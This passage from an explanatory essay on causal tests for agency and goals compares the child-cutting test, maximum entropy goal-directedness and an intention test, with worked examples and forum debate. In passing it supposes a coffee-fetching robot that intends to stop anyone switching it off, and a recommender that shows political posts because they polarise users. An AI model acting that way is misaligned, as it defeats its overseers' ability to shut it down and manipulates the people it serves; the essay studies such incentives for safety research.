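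The redrawing does help if $V$ is a separate thing she values about fitness, such as feeling well on race day. The organisers could then announce that every runner will get a pill that makes them feel equally well whether or not they are fit. Knowing this, she would have only the prize to train for, and the handicap would make her rest.

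## Where the test gives wrong or relative answers

Assumption 1 requires each connected group of decisions and utilities to belong to a single agent and to contain at least one decision and one utility. Kenton and colleagues consider it the most restrictive of their five assumptions because it excludes games that people might well want to study. They give two examples that violate it. They think Algorithm 1 draws the right mechanised graph in both, but Algorithm 2 makes a mistake when it uses that graph to assign labels and colours.

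### Two agents with one utility

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility $U$ that depends on a preference $\theta$ only the human knows. Kenton and colleagues draw a version in which each makes two decisions, and all four affect $U$. The human's choices depend on $\theta$, and the robot sees those choices.

A one-round version with invented details is enough to trace the terminal edges. A woman wants either tea or coffee ($\theta$), with equal probability. She points at one of two tins ($H$). The robot sees only the gesture and brews one of the drinks ($R$). $U$ is 1 if the drink matches $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

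- Suppose the experimenter makes the robot brew whatever the woman points at, and then reverses $U$ so that it is 1 when the drink doesn't match. The woman's best rule is now to point at the wrong tin, so there is an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde H$.
- Suppose instead that the experimenter makes her point honestly, and then reverses $U$. The robot's best rule is now to brew the other drink, so there is an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde R$.

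Both arrows are terminal because $U$ has no children to cut, and neither the woman nor the robot would respond if their own choices had no effect. Both arrows start at $\tilde U$, so they connect $H$, $R$ and $U$ into one group, which Algorithm 2 gives one colour. The same thing happens with four decisions. Assumption 1 fails because one connected group contains two agents.

The algorithm still labels $U$ a utility, so this matters only to someone who wants to know which agent each utility belongs to.

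Kenton and colleagues suggest separating such agents by a condition called sufficient recall, which an agent meets if the arrows among its own decision rules form no cycle. In the tea example, the woman's best gesture depends on how the robot interprets gestures, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she gestures. Because these two rules form a cycle, a single agent with sufficient recall couldn't be making both decisions.

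This would work for the tea example but not in general. A forgetful person who leaves herself a note about which drink to make has the same cycle between writing the note and reading it, even though she is only one agent. If the robot could see $\theta$ for itself, it wouldn't need to know how the woman gestures, so the cycle would disappear and the algorithm would again have no basis for separating the woman and the robot.

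### Utilities the agent's choice cannot reach

The second example has two agents, $A$ and $B$, named after their decisions. $A$'s choice affects $B$'s utility but not her own, while $B$'s choice affects both utilities. The arrows are

$$A \to U^B \leftarrow B \to U^A.$$

Suppose Ann decides whether to bake a cake, and Ben decides whether to visit her, without knowing whether she has baked. A visit is worth 1 to him if there is cake and $-1$ if there isn't, and staying at home is worth 0. Ann only wants company, so her utility is 1 if he visits and 0 if he doesn't, whether or not she bakes.

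The test works for Ben. He visits if Ann always bakes, but stays at home if the experimenter also reverses his taste for cake. This gives a terminal edge $\tilde U^B \to \tilde B$. Ann's baking also gives an edge $\tilde A \to \tilde B$, since he visits if she always bakes and stays at home if she never does. This edge isn't terminal, because he would ignore her baking if it no longer affected how much he enjoyed the visit.

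When Algorithm 1 checks whether Ann's rule responds to a change in one mechanism, it fixes the others, including Ben's rule. Whatever Ben's rule is, baking doesn't change whether he comes, so all of Ann's rules have the same expected utility. By Assumption 3, she sticks to the one she prefers. No arrow runs into $\tilde A$ or out of $\tilde U^A$, so Algorithm 2 labels both her decision and her utility as chance variables. Assumption 1 fails because no path links the two.

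Yet Ann does have a reason to bake if Ben knows her habits. Her decision rule affects his, which affects whether he visits:

$$\tilde A \to \tilde B \to B \to U^A.$$

Kenton and colleagues note that Assumptions 2 and 3 rule out agents who use this path. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a rational agent would use it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller sum beside it. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if she predicted that the agent would take the box alone. The agent's decision comes too late to affect her prediction, but she may have based it on the kind of rule the agent follows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws this problem as a mechanised graph, which has a separate node for the decision rule.

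Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit such paths and how to generalise Algorithm 2 to cover them. Changing Algorithm 2 alone may not be enough. If Ann knows that the experimenter has fixed Ben's rule, she has no reason to bake, even if she is a strategist. To detect her utility, an experiment would have to let Ben adapt, which would make it harder to tell whether she was responding to the change itself or to Ben.

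### The thermometer in three models

Even when all the assumptions hold, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a utility but includes its parents, the algorithm labels the parents as utilities. If the modeller leaves out a decision but includes its children, the algorithm labels the children as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint $B$. The blueprint determines the thermometer $T$ that someone builds from it, and $T$ determines whether the reading is correct ($C$). Three modellers describe the same events.

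| Variables in the model | Terminal edge | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B \to T \to C$ | $\tilde C \to \tilde B$ | blueprint | correct reading |
| $T \to C$ | $\tilde C \to \tilde T$ | thermometer | correct reading |
| $B \to T$ | $\tilde T \to \tilde B$ | blueprint | thermometer |

In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by another convention (a change in $\tilde T$) or if people measured temperature on another scale (a change in $\tilde C$). She would stop caring about the builders' convention if the correctness of the reading no longer depended on the thermometer, so the thermometer is only a means to a correct reading.

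In the third model, she responds to the builders' convention exactly as before. But the thermometer has no children, so it has no outgoing arrows to cut, and the arrow from the thermometer's mechanism counts as terminal.

The thermometer's mechanism, $\tilde T$, responds to the temperature scale only in the second model, but the two models are compatible because $\tilde T$ stands for something different in each. In the first model, it is the way a blueprint becomes a thermometer. In the second, it is the overall distribution of thermometers that get made, which includes the designer's work.

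Likewise, if the model of the runner contains only her training and her fitness, the test labels fitness a utility even if she wants only the prize. If the model contains the prize but not the holiday she would spend it on, the test may label the prize a utility only because the holiday is missing.

### Whether this is a defect

*Agency from a causal perspective*, the 2023 essay with Mr Jones and his sprinkler, accepts the relativity. If the sprinkler broke, *Agency from a causal perspective* notes, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to every attribution of agency. On this view, nobody can call a system an agent without first choosing

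- where the system ends and its environment begins
- a set of causal variables, or something similar, for deciding whether the system causes its own actions
- a principle for recognising when it is really pursuing a goal
- which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation.

The paper calls these choices a reference frame and considers each of them arbitrary.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on someone's perspective and not be an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and argues that only systems capable of the highest class can have genuine agency.

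This objection seems too strong for utility labels. Two experimenters who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and change them, should get the same labels. The three thermometer models don't contradict each other about any experiment that they can all describe. The first model allows an experiment that the third doesn't, cutting the thermometer off from the correct reading. Direct causes are relative in much the same way. The arrow from smoking to cancer disappears once the modeller adds the cell damage through which smoking causes cancer, but few people conclude that causation is subjective.

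Still, this relativity is a problem for someone who wants to know what an agent values for its own sake, because a missing variable can produce a false label without any sign of error. It affects positive results more than negative ones. Suppose the organisers have turned the prize into a lottery and the runner ignores news about the training plan, so the test finds that fitness is not a utility. If fitness also led to something else she valued, such as a longer life, she would have kept responding to the news. Adding longevity to the model therefore won't turn fitness into a utility, unless the value of fitness and some omitted drawback had exactly cancelled out, which is unlikely. If she does keep responding, the test labels fitness a utility, but adding another reason she might want to be fit could overturn that label.

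It is unclear how far one can simplify a model before the test's answers change. In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton said he had no results on this, but he expected merging variables to change the number of agents and the labels, not whether the test finds any agency at all. The paper, however, warns that the level of detail may also affect whether the test finds an agent. It clearly does in the extreme case, since a model that contains only the thermometer has one mechanism and therefore no arrows between mechanisms, so the test finds no agent.

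### When the labels are right and the conclusion is wrong

The test labels the variables correctly for the recommender system that maximises predicted clicks, but conclusions drawn from the labelled graph can still be wrong, depending on how the system's designers built the click predictor.

In the earlier example, political posts polarise most users and get clicks with probability 0.75, compared with 0.45 for apolitical posts. Users who aren't polarised click on political posts with probability 0.4. Suppose no user is polarised beforehand. One team of designers trains the predictor on past users, whose opinions the posts had already influenced. Another team trains it to predict how users would respond with their original opinions.

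Now suppose that users become immune, so that posts no longer polarise anyone, and that each team trains its predictor again.

| Training data for the predictor | Predicted clicks before (political, apolitical) | Predicted clicks after | Posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past users, after influence | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45 | political, then apolitical |
| Users with their original opinions | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45 | apolitical throughout |

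The first system changes its behaviour only because its predictor changed. If the experimenter had kept the old predictor, it would have continued showing political posts to users who no longer responded to them. The second system doesn't react.

Both systems have the same game graph, and by the 2021 criteria neither has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. This is literally true, because polarising today's user doesn't raise the number of clicks a finished predictor assigns to a post. But the first system shows political posts because they polarise people, and an engineer who judged it safe from the graph alone would miss this. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had the second kind of predictor in mind.

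The theorem doesn't rule out this mistake, because all five of its assumptions hold. In the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues, arrows between mechanisms may run only into decision rules, so these games can't include the arrow from users' opinions to the predictor. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the incentive criteria might extend to mechanisms that depend on each other, but leave this for later work.

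### What counts as a mechanism

Roman Leventov, another commenter on the post by Kenton and colleagues, thought the recommender's graph was wrong from the start. Its ordinary variables include a model of the user's original opinions, which the system consults when choosing posts. Leventov argued that this model is the mechanism of those opinions, and that it appears among the ordinary variables only because other variables depend on it.

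His general complaint was that there is no clear boundary between object-level variables and mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows that where the boundary is drawn can determine whether the 2022 algorithm finds an agent. Its version of the mouse example has the same causal structure as the original but treats none of the variables as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the original but not in this version.

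Even experienced modellers have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Kenton and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier paper, co-written by Everitt, about systems whose actions a human may override. The paper's diagram showed the system's policy as an ordinary variable, with an arrow into it from the override. This suggested that, before acting, the system could see whether the human had overridden it. In the corrected diagram the arrow runs between mechanisms, so it means only that the system's policy takes account of how overriding works.

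Everitt suggested that repeated trials provide the boundary, but this assumes that mechanisms change only between trials. Leventov objected that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others can anticipate this. There would then be an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 stops with an error if it finds such an arrow.

A modeller can often avoid this error by treating the event as an observation. For example, a runner who gives up training after an injury may have been following the rule "train unless injured" all along. But this works only if the modeller anticipated the event and included it in the model.

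#### Mechanisms nobody can measure or set

Kenton and colleagues require that it be clear how to measure and change every variable, including every mechanism. Leventov agreed with the requirement but thought that much of the paper ignored it. He argued that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it and people learn about it only by watching the variable it governs. In that case, he added, the arrow should point from the variable to the mechanism. For example, a mouse learns how icy the floor is by slipping on it, so its position affects its idea of the ice.

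He also described human preferences as an intermediate case. People can report their preferences, so a researcher can observe something about them separately from behaviour, but she can't set them to whatever value she likes.

The argument is weaker for the mouse than for people's preferences. An experimenter can sand the floor, so the ice has a mechanism whatever the mouse believes. But Leventov is right that the mouse responds to what it believes about the ice. If the mouse doesn't notice the sand, its behaviour stays the same and the test finds no arrow. If the experimenter convinces the mouse that an unchanged floor has changed, its behaviour changes. The test therefore depends on the mouse having correct beliefs about what the experimenter has changed, which Assumption 2 takes for granted.

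For mechanisms that nobody can change, *Agency from a causal perspective* mentions another approach, inferring causal relations with algorithmic information theory, which measures how much a description of one thing helps to shorten a description of another. This approach might show, for example, that a species' behaviour and its environment are not independent. But the child-cutting test needs more than dependence, since it compares what an agent does before and after a cut. When nobody can make the cut, a modeller can only argue about what the agent would have done.

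### Thermostats and trained policies

The problem of deciding what counts as a rule is most obvious with systems that never change their rule. For example, an experimenter who rewires the heater finds no decision or utility if she tests the thermostat alone, but finds both if she includes its designers. Kenton and colleagues accept this result and think it reveals something important, namely that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

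But including the creation process can hide differences in what it produces. Suppose a program is trained in a maze where the cheese is always on the right. It might learn to go right, or it might learn to follow the smell of cheese. If the experimenter retrains it with the cheese on the left, it goes left in either case, so cheese gets the utility label in both. The label describes what the training rewarded. To find out how the original trained program would behave in a new maze, the experimenter has to put it in one without retraining it.

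Everitt traced the agency of reflexes and ants back to evolution. He wanted a concept of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described these ideas as half-developed.

A year later, *Agency from a causal perspective*, by Everitt and others, drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. The essay proposes interventions at different timescales to measure how fast a system adapts. Room temperature could then count as a utility on the timescale of designing thermostats,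 while no variable would count as one over a single winter evening.

Some systems don't fit neatly on either timescale. The essay places language models at the most advanced of Dennett's levels, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt, although their trained parameters stay fixed while they process it. Another example is a thermostat with a memory, which switches the heater off after recording that the room gets colder whenever the heater is on. The modeller can describe this thermostat in two ways that predict the same temperatures. If she treats each evening as a trial and the thermostat's memory as part of its rule, the rule has adapted to the new wiring. If she treats the recorded temperatures as observations, the thermostat has followed one fixed rule throughout and isn't an agent.

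### The number of experiments

Checking for a single arrow with Algorithm 1 can take a lot of work. In the mouse example, suppose the experimenter tries only ten values each for the ice and the cheese odds. To rule out an arrow from the mouse's position to its decision rule, she has to compare two positions under every combination of the other four variables. That makes

$$2 \times (2 \times 2 \times 10 \times 10) = 800$$

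settings, and she has to let the mouse learn the odds before measuring its rule. Another two-valued variable, with a mechanism that has ten settings, would raise the number to 16,000. She could skip most of these if she already knew that the mouse can't adapt within a trial, but then she would be assuming part of what the algorithm is supposed to discover.

Kenton suggested merging variables in such cases, at the risk of changing the labels. Everitt had called the practicality of the algorithms almost irrelevant, and a reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems. In the thread under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He wrote that it matters that the experiments are possible in principle, because this makes it clear what a claim about agents means. He didn't expect anyone to run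 an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, at least not yet, and he said that automatic inference had never been the purpose of causal influence diagrams.

This is a reasonable defence of the definition. The thermometer and the recommender are thought experiments, and they are useful even if nobody carries them out. But it also means that the theorem gives little guidance on collecting evidence about a real agent, which makes mistakes and can be tested only a limited number of times.

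Simulations suggest that an agent's decisions can reveal a good deal about causes even if the agent is far from perfect. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reverses the problem by assuming that the experimenter knows the utility and wants to find the causal structure. For example, the decision might be whether to give a patient a painkiller, with the change in symptoms as the utility. The experimenter changes two hidden variables and observes only how the agent's decision responds. The simulated agents' choices could fall short of the best available by up to a fixed amount. Even when this amount was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the method found the correct structure in about 90% of randomly generated diagrams. These experiments took the utility as given, so they don't show whether an agent's decisions would reveal it as reliably.

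### Labels without degrees

Leventov also objected that agency is a matter of degree, while the algorithm either finds an agent or doesn't. The utility labels are also all-or-nothing. Suppose the mouse values cheese at 100 and the warmth of the right-hand square at 1. In the ordinary maze, warmth changes its choice only if the probability that the cheese is on the right is between 0.495 and 0.5. But if the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, warmth is the mouse's only reason to prefer one side, and it responds to the ice because of the warmth. The algorithm therefore labels both position and cheese as utilities.

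The definition of a terminal edge requires only that the decision rule change under at least one setting. A terminal edge can therefore reveal a faint preference, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is.

*Agency from a causal perspective* suggests grading adaptation by its speed, how much worse an agent does after an intervention than before, how many kinds of change in the environment it copes with, and how many different utilities it can learn to pursue. These measures would distinguish a human from a thermostat, but they wouldn't show that the mouse cares a hundred times more about cheese than about warmth.

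## Tests by prediction and by intention, from 2024

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three co-authors, gives a candidate goal a graded score based on how well it predicts what an agent does. Another 2024 paper gives a method for identifying which outcomes an agent intended, meaning those that gave it a reason to act as it did. Both methods work in models that don't contain the agent's utility, but neither can reliably distinguish a utility from a step on the way to it.

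### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The measure follows Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right ($S$), each with probability 1/2, then chooses a direction ($D$) and either gets the cheese or doesn't ($T$). There is no ice, so the mouse never slips. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time.

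To judge how well "it wants cheese" predicts this, we need to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. We can't assume that it would always succeed, because a clumsy mouse may want cheese too. So for each level of expected utility that the mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it (in technical terms, the one with maximum entropy). This gives a family of model mice, $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$, that share a goal but differ in competence. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the best predictor in this family over blind guessing:

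$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent actually follows, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at decision $D$.

With a single decision, each model mouse chooses option $d$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid d, s])$. The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the mouse almost always picks the better option. The calculation then goes as follows:

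1. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. A model mouse heads for the cheese with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$.
2. The best predictor matches the real mouse's 80%, so $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$.
3. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$.
4. Blind guessing gives $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$.
5. The score is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$.

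A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score measures evidence per trial. Over 100 trials, a score of 0.19 adds up to about 19, so the record would typically be more than a hundred million times as probable under the cheese-seeking model as under random guessing.

Letting $\beta$ vary makes the score independent of the units of utility. If $\beta$ were always 1, doubling the utility of cheese would change the average log probability from $-0.13$ to $-0.018$ for a mouse that always gets the cheese, even though it behaves the same way. A goal that the agent can't affect always scores 0. But the score is the same for seeking a goal as for avoiding it equally often, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, with a negative $\beta$.

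If the experimenter doesn't know the utility function, she can name a set of target variables $\mathbf{T}$ and take the highest score that any function of them achieves:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf{T}}(D) = \max_{\mathcal{U}:\, \mathrm{dom}(\mathbf{T}) \to \mathbb{R}} \mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi).$$

For the cheese there are really only three functions to try, since the mouse may like cheese, dislike it or not care.

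### The experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent gets 10 points on a goal square, $-10$ on a cliff square and $-1$ anywhere else.

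To score the actual reward, the program starts with some $\beta$ and works out the model agent's policy backwards from the last step. If the real agent gets more reward than the model agent, the program raises $\beta$; otherwise, it lowers $\beta$. To score an unknown goal, the program also adjusts a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square. This search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

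In the first experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When a tenth of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 on the actual reward but 26.1 on the best utility function the search found. When half were random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and when nine tenths were random, both were below 0.1.

The scores fell as the agent became less competent, as they should. But a utility function that the search found predicted the agent's behaviour much better than its actual reward did. This is probably because a competent agent pursuing the actual reward would almost never step off the cliff, while an agent that occasionally moves at random will sometimes do so. The actual reward can explain those falls only with a low $\beta$, which worsens its predictions of the other moves.

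The second experiment used agents that played perfectly and varied the number of goal squares:

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More goal squares make the task easier, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The actual reward's score therefore drops, apart from a small rise at the end. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better. (With one goal square, the search found nothing as good as the actual reward, which suggests that it stopped too early.)

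### Mediators score at least as high

A similar problem arises for anything on the way to a goal. Suppose a set of variables $\mathbf{M}$ d-separates the decisions from the target $\mathbf{T}$. MacDermott and colleagues prove that then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf{T}}(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf{M}}(D).$$

The proof turns any goal about $\mathbf{T}$ into an equivalent goal about $\mathbf{M}$. Give each value $\mathbf{m}$ the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it:

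$$\mathcal{U}^{\mathbf{M}}(\mathbf{m}) = \sum_{\mathbf{t}} P(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{m}) \, \mathcal{U}^{\mathbf{T}}(\mathbf{t}).$$

Because of the d-separation, $P(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{m})$ doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. The two goals therefore have the same model agents and give the same predictions. Other goals defined on the mediators may give better predictions.

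The runner's training affects the prize only through her fitness. If she trains in 80% of seasons, fitness and the prize both score 0.19, whether she wants fitness or the prize.

A mediator can score higher than the true utility. Suppose a mouse chooses among three tunnels, the second and third contain cheese, and it always takes the third. A perfect cheese-seeker has no reason to prefer the third tunnel to the second, so the cheese scores only $\log\tfrac12 - \log\tfrac13 \approx 0.41$. A preference for the third tunnel scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, although the mouse may want only cheese.

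The measure works better when the agent must act differently in different circumstances to reach its goal. The mouse that sees the cheese goes left about as often as right, so a preference for one side predicts its choices no better than chance. Its position therefore scores 0, while the cheese scores 0.19. Position alone doesn't separate the decision from the cheese, because the cheese's location affects both.

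But position and cheese location together do separate them, and as a pair they score as high as the cheese. The cheese scores at least as high as any variable that depends on it alone, such as a full stomach, even if the mouse eats only to be full. MacDermott and colleagues call such mediators pseudo-terminal goals. They consider them useful because one can find out that an agent has a goal without following its plans arbitrarily far into the future. But the theorem also makes it harder to identify the utility variable, since the variable with the highest score may be only a mediator.

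They suggest that interventions might help to distinguish true goals from spurious ones, and leave this to future work. The runner example shows how this could work. Suppose the organisers award the prize by lottery, and we score her choices under the original training plan and the harsh one together, with equal weight. If she wants to be fit, she trains under the first plan and rests under the second, and fitness scores 0.69. If she wants only the prize, the lottery leaves her indifferent between training and resting. If she always trains when indifferent, she trains under both plans, and fitness scores 0, because any preference for fitness that predicts training under the first plan predicts resting under the second.

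This would add a number to the child-cutting test, but not a measure of how much she values fitness. A faint preference that she always acts on scores as high as a strong one. (The mouse's slight taste for warmth would get the maximum score once the cheese no longer depended on its position.)

The score also depends on the choice of variables. An agent that never varies its behaviour gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because one can always suppose that it likes doing exactly what it does. If the chosen variables leave out what the agent really wants, its score may be misleadingly low.

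### Intended outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from an agent's reasons for its choice. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example of insurance fraud, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 10 to him and the trouble of starting a fire is worth -1. Burning the garage is then worth 9 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

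- If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10. Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the payout.
- If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. He would still want the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 3 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 2, but if two were guaranteed, it would be worth 4. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, is just large enough to change her decision. Any two benefits form such a set, so all three are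 intended. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is in none of these sets, because any set that includes it would be large enough without it.

The definition needs another refinement to account for luck. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine heads into the minefield by chance, the spy wanted this to happen but didn't intentionally cause it. The definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in certain settings, where a setting is a combination of values of the background variables.

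In full, an agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcome of a variable $O$ in a setting if there are a set $\mathbf{Y}$ containing $O$, a set of settings for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ (together called $\mathbf{W}$) and an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}\right].$$

The setting in question must be among those chosen for $O$, and no smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality. On its right side, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but in the chosen settings the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$.

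The causal model in this definition represents the agent's beliefs. If a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, the man didn't intend that death, because in his model the pedestrian is someone else.

### Means count as intended

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through the outcome variable to a utility. They also prove that for every graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the outcome intended. They point out that this is also the criterion for an instrumental control incentive.

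In Bob's graph, the path from the fire through the payout to his utility meets the criterion. Alice's car fails the criterion because it has no path to Bob's utility.

The criterion covers both means and ends, as a theory of intention should. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to stop anyone from switching the robot off first. If one of these steps were sure to happen anyway, the robot would not need to bring it about.

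The definition therefore can't pick out utilities, even for someone who knows all the expected utilities. An example is the runner who, as before, gives equal weight to fitness and the prize. Each guarantee gives her what she would have got by training.

| What she values | Training | Resting, with fitness guaranteed | Resting, with the prize guaranteed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | both |
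| Fitness only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | fitness |
| Both | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.80 | fitness |

Fitness is intended in every row. Worse, the prize isn't intended in the last row, although she values it. Guaranteeing her fitness is enough to make resting as good as training, since the prize depends on fitness, so a set that contains both is larger than necessary. (This assumes that training never makes her less fit. The example isn't from the paper.)

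Redrawing the graph as before, with a separate childless node $V$ for the value of fitness, would fix the last row. Resting is worth 1.05 with $V$ guaranteed and 0.80 with the prize guaranteed. It reaches 1.30 only when both are guaranteed, so she intends both. But she would still intend to be fit in the first row, where fitness is only a means.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Applying the inequality requires knowing the agent's utility function and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that requires neither. The experimenter guarantees the outcomes in question, lets the agent take this into account and sees whether its policy changes. If the policy changes, and no smaller set of guarantees changes it, the agent intended those outcomes.

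The model need not contain a utility variable, but the theorem that connects the two definitions assumes that a utility exists. The definitions agree if the agent maximises its expected utility after every intervention and chooses its current policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. The second condition matters for the runner because the table shows her as indifferent whenever an intended outcome is guaranteed. If she trained out of habit when indifferent, the test would not detect her reason for training. Kenton and colleagues break ties by a fixed order of preference, which allows this habit, so the two tests need different assumptions about ties. In practice, a small penalty for training would break the tie.

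Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin wasn't enough of a reason for what it did. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end of the level when it had a coin in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Nobody retrained the programs between the two conditions, so the results concern the finished programs and not just what their training rewarded.

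They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to seek help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes benchmarks built on the same idea.

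In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have made it give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness.

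On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Heckerman and Shachter's gift of stolen money has the same fault. The test also assumes that the experimenter's causal model matches the agent's, which would be false if the first explanation is right.

### The three tests compared

| | Child-cutting test | Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Behavioural intention |
|---|---|---|---|
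| Data needed | the agent's decision rule under many settings of the mechanisms | a record of its observations and decisions, and what other policies would achieve | its policy before and after each guarantee |
| Interventions needed | changes to mechanisms, including cuts, to which the agent can adapt | none on the variables, but the experimenter must be able to run other policies | guaranteed outcomes, to which the agent can adapt |
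| Kind of answer | yes or no | graded | yes or no |
| Separates utilities from mediators? | yes, under its five assumptions | not if the mediators separate the decision from the utility | no, it counts both as intended |

The intention test comes close to separating them in one case. If the runner keeps training when the prize is guaranteed, she must have another reason to train, and fitness is the only one left in this model. The guarantee works like a cut because it makes the prize independent of her fitness. To find out whether fitness was that reason, the experimenter would then have to change how training affects fitness, which is the next step of the child-cutting test.

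### From a known utility to unknown causes

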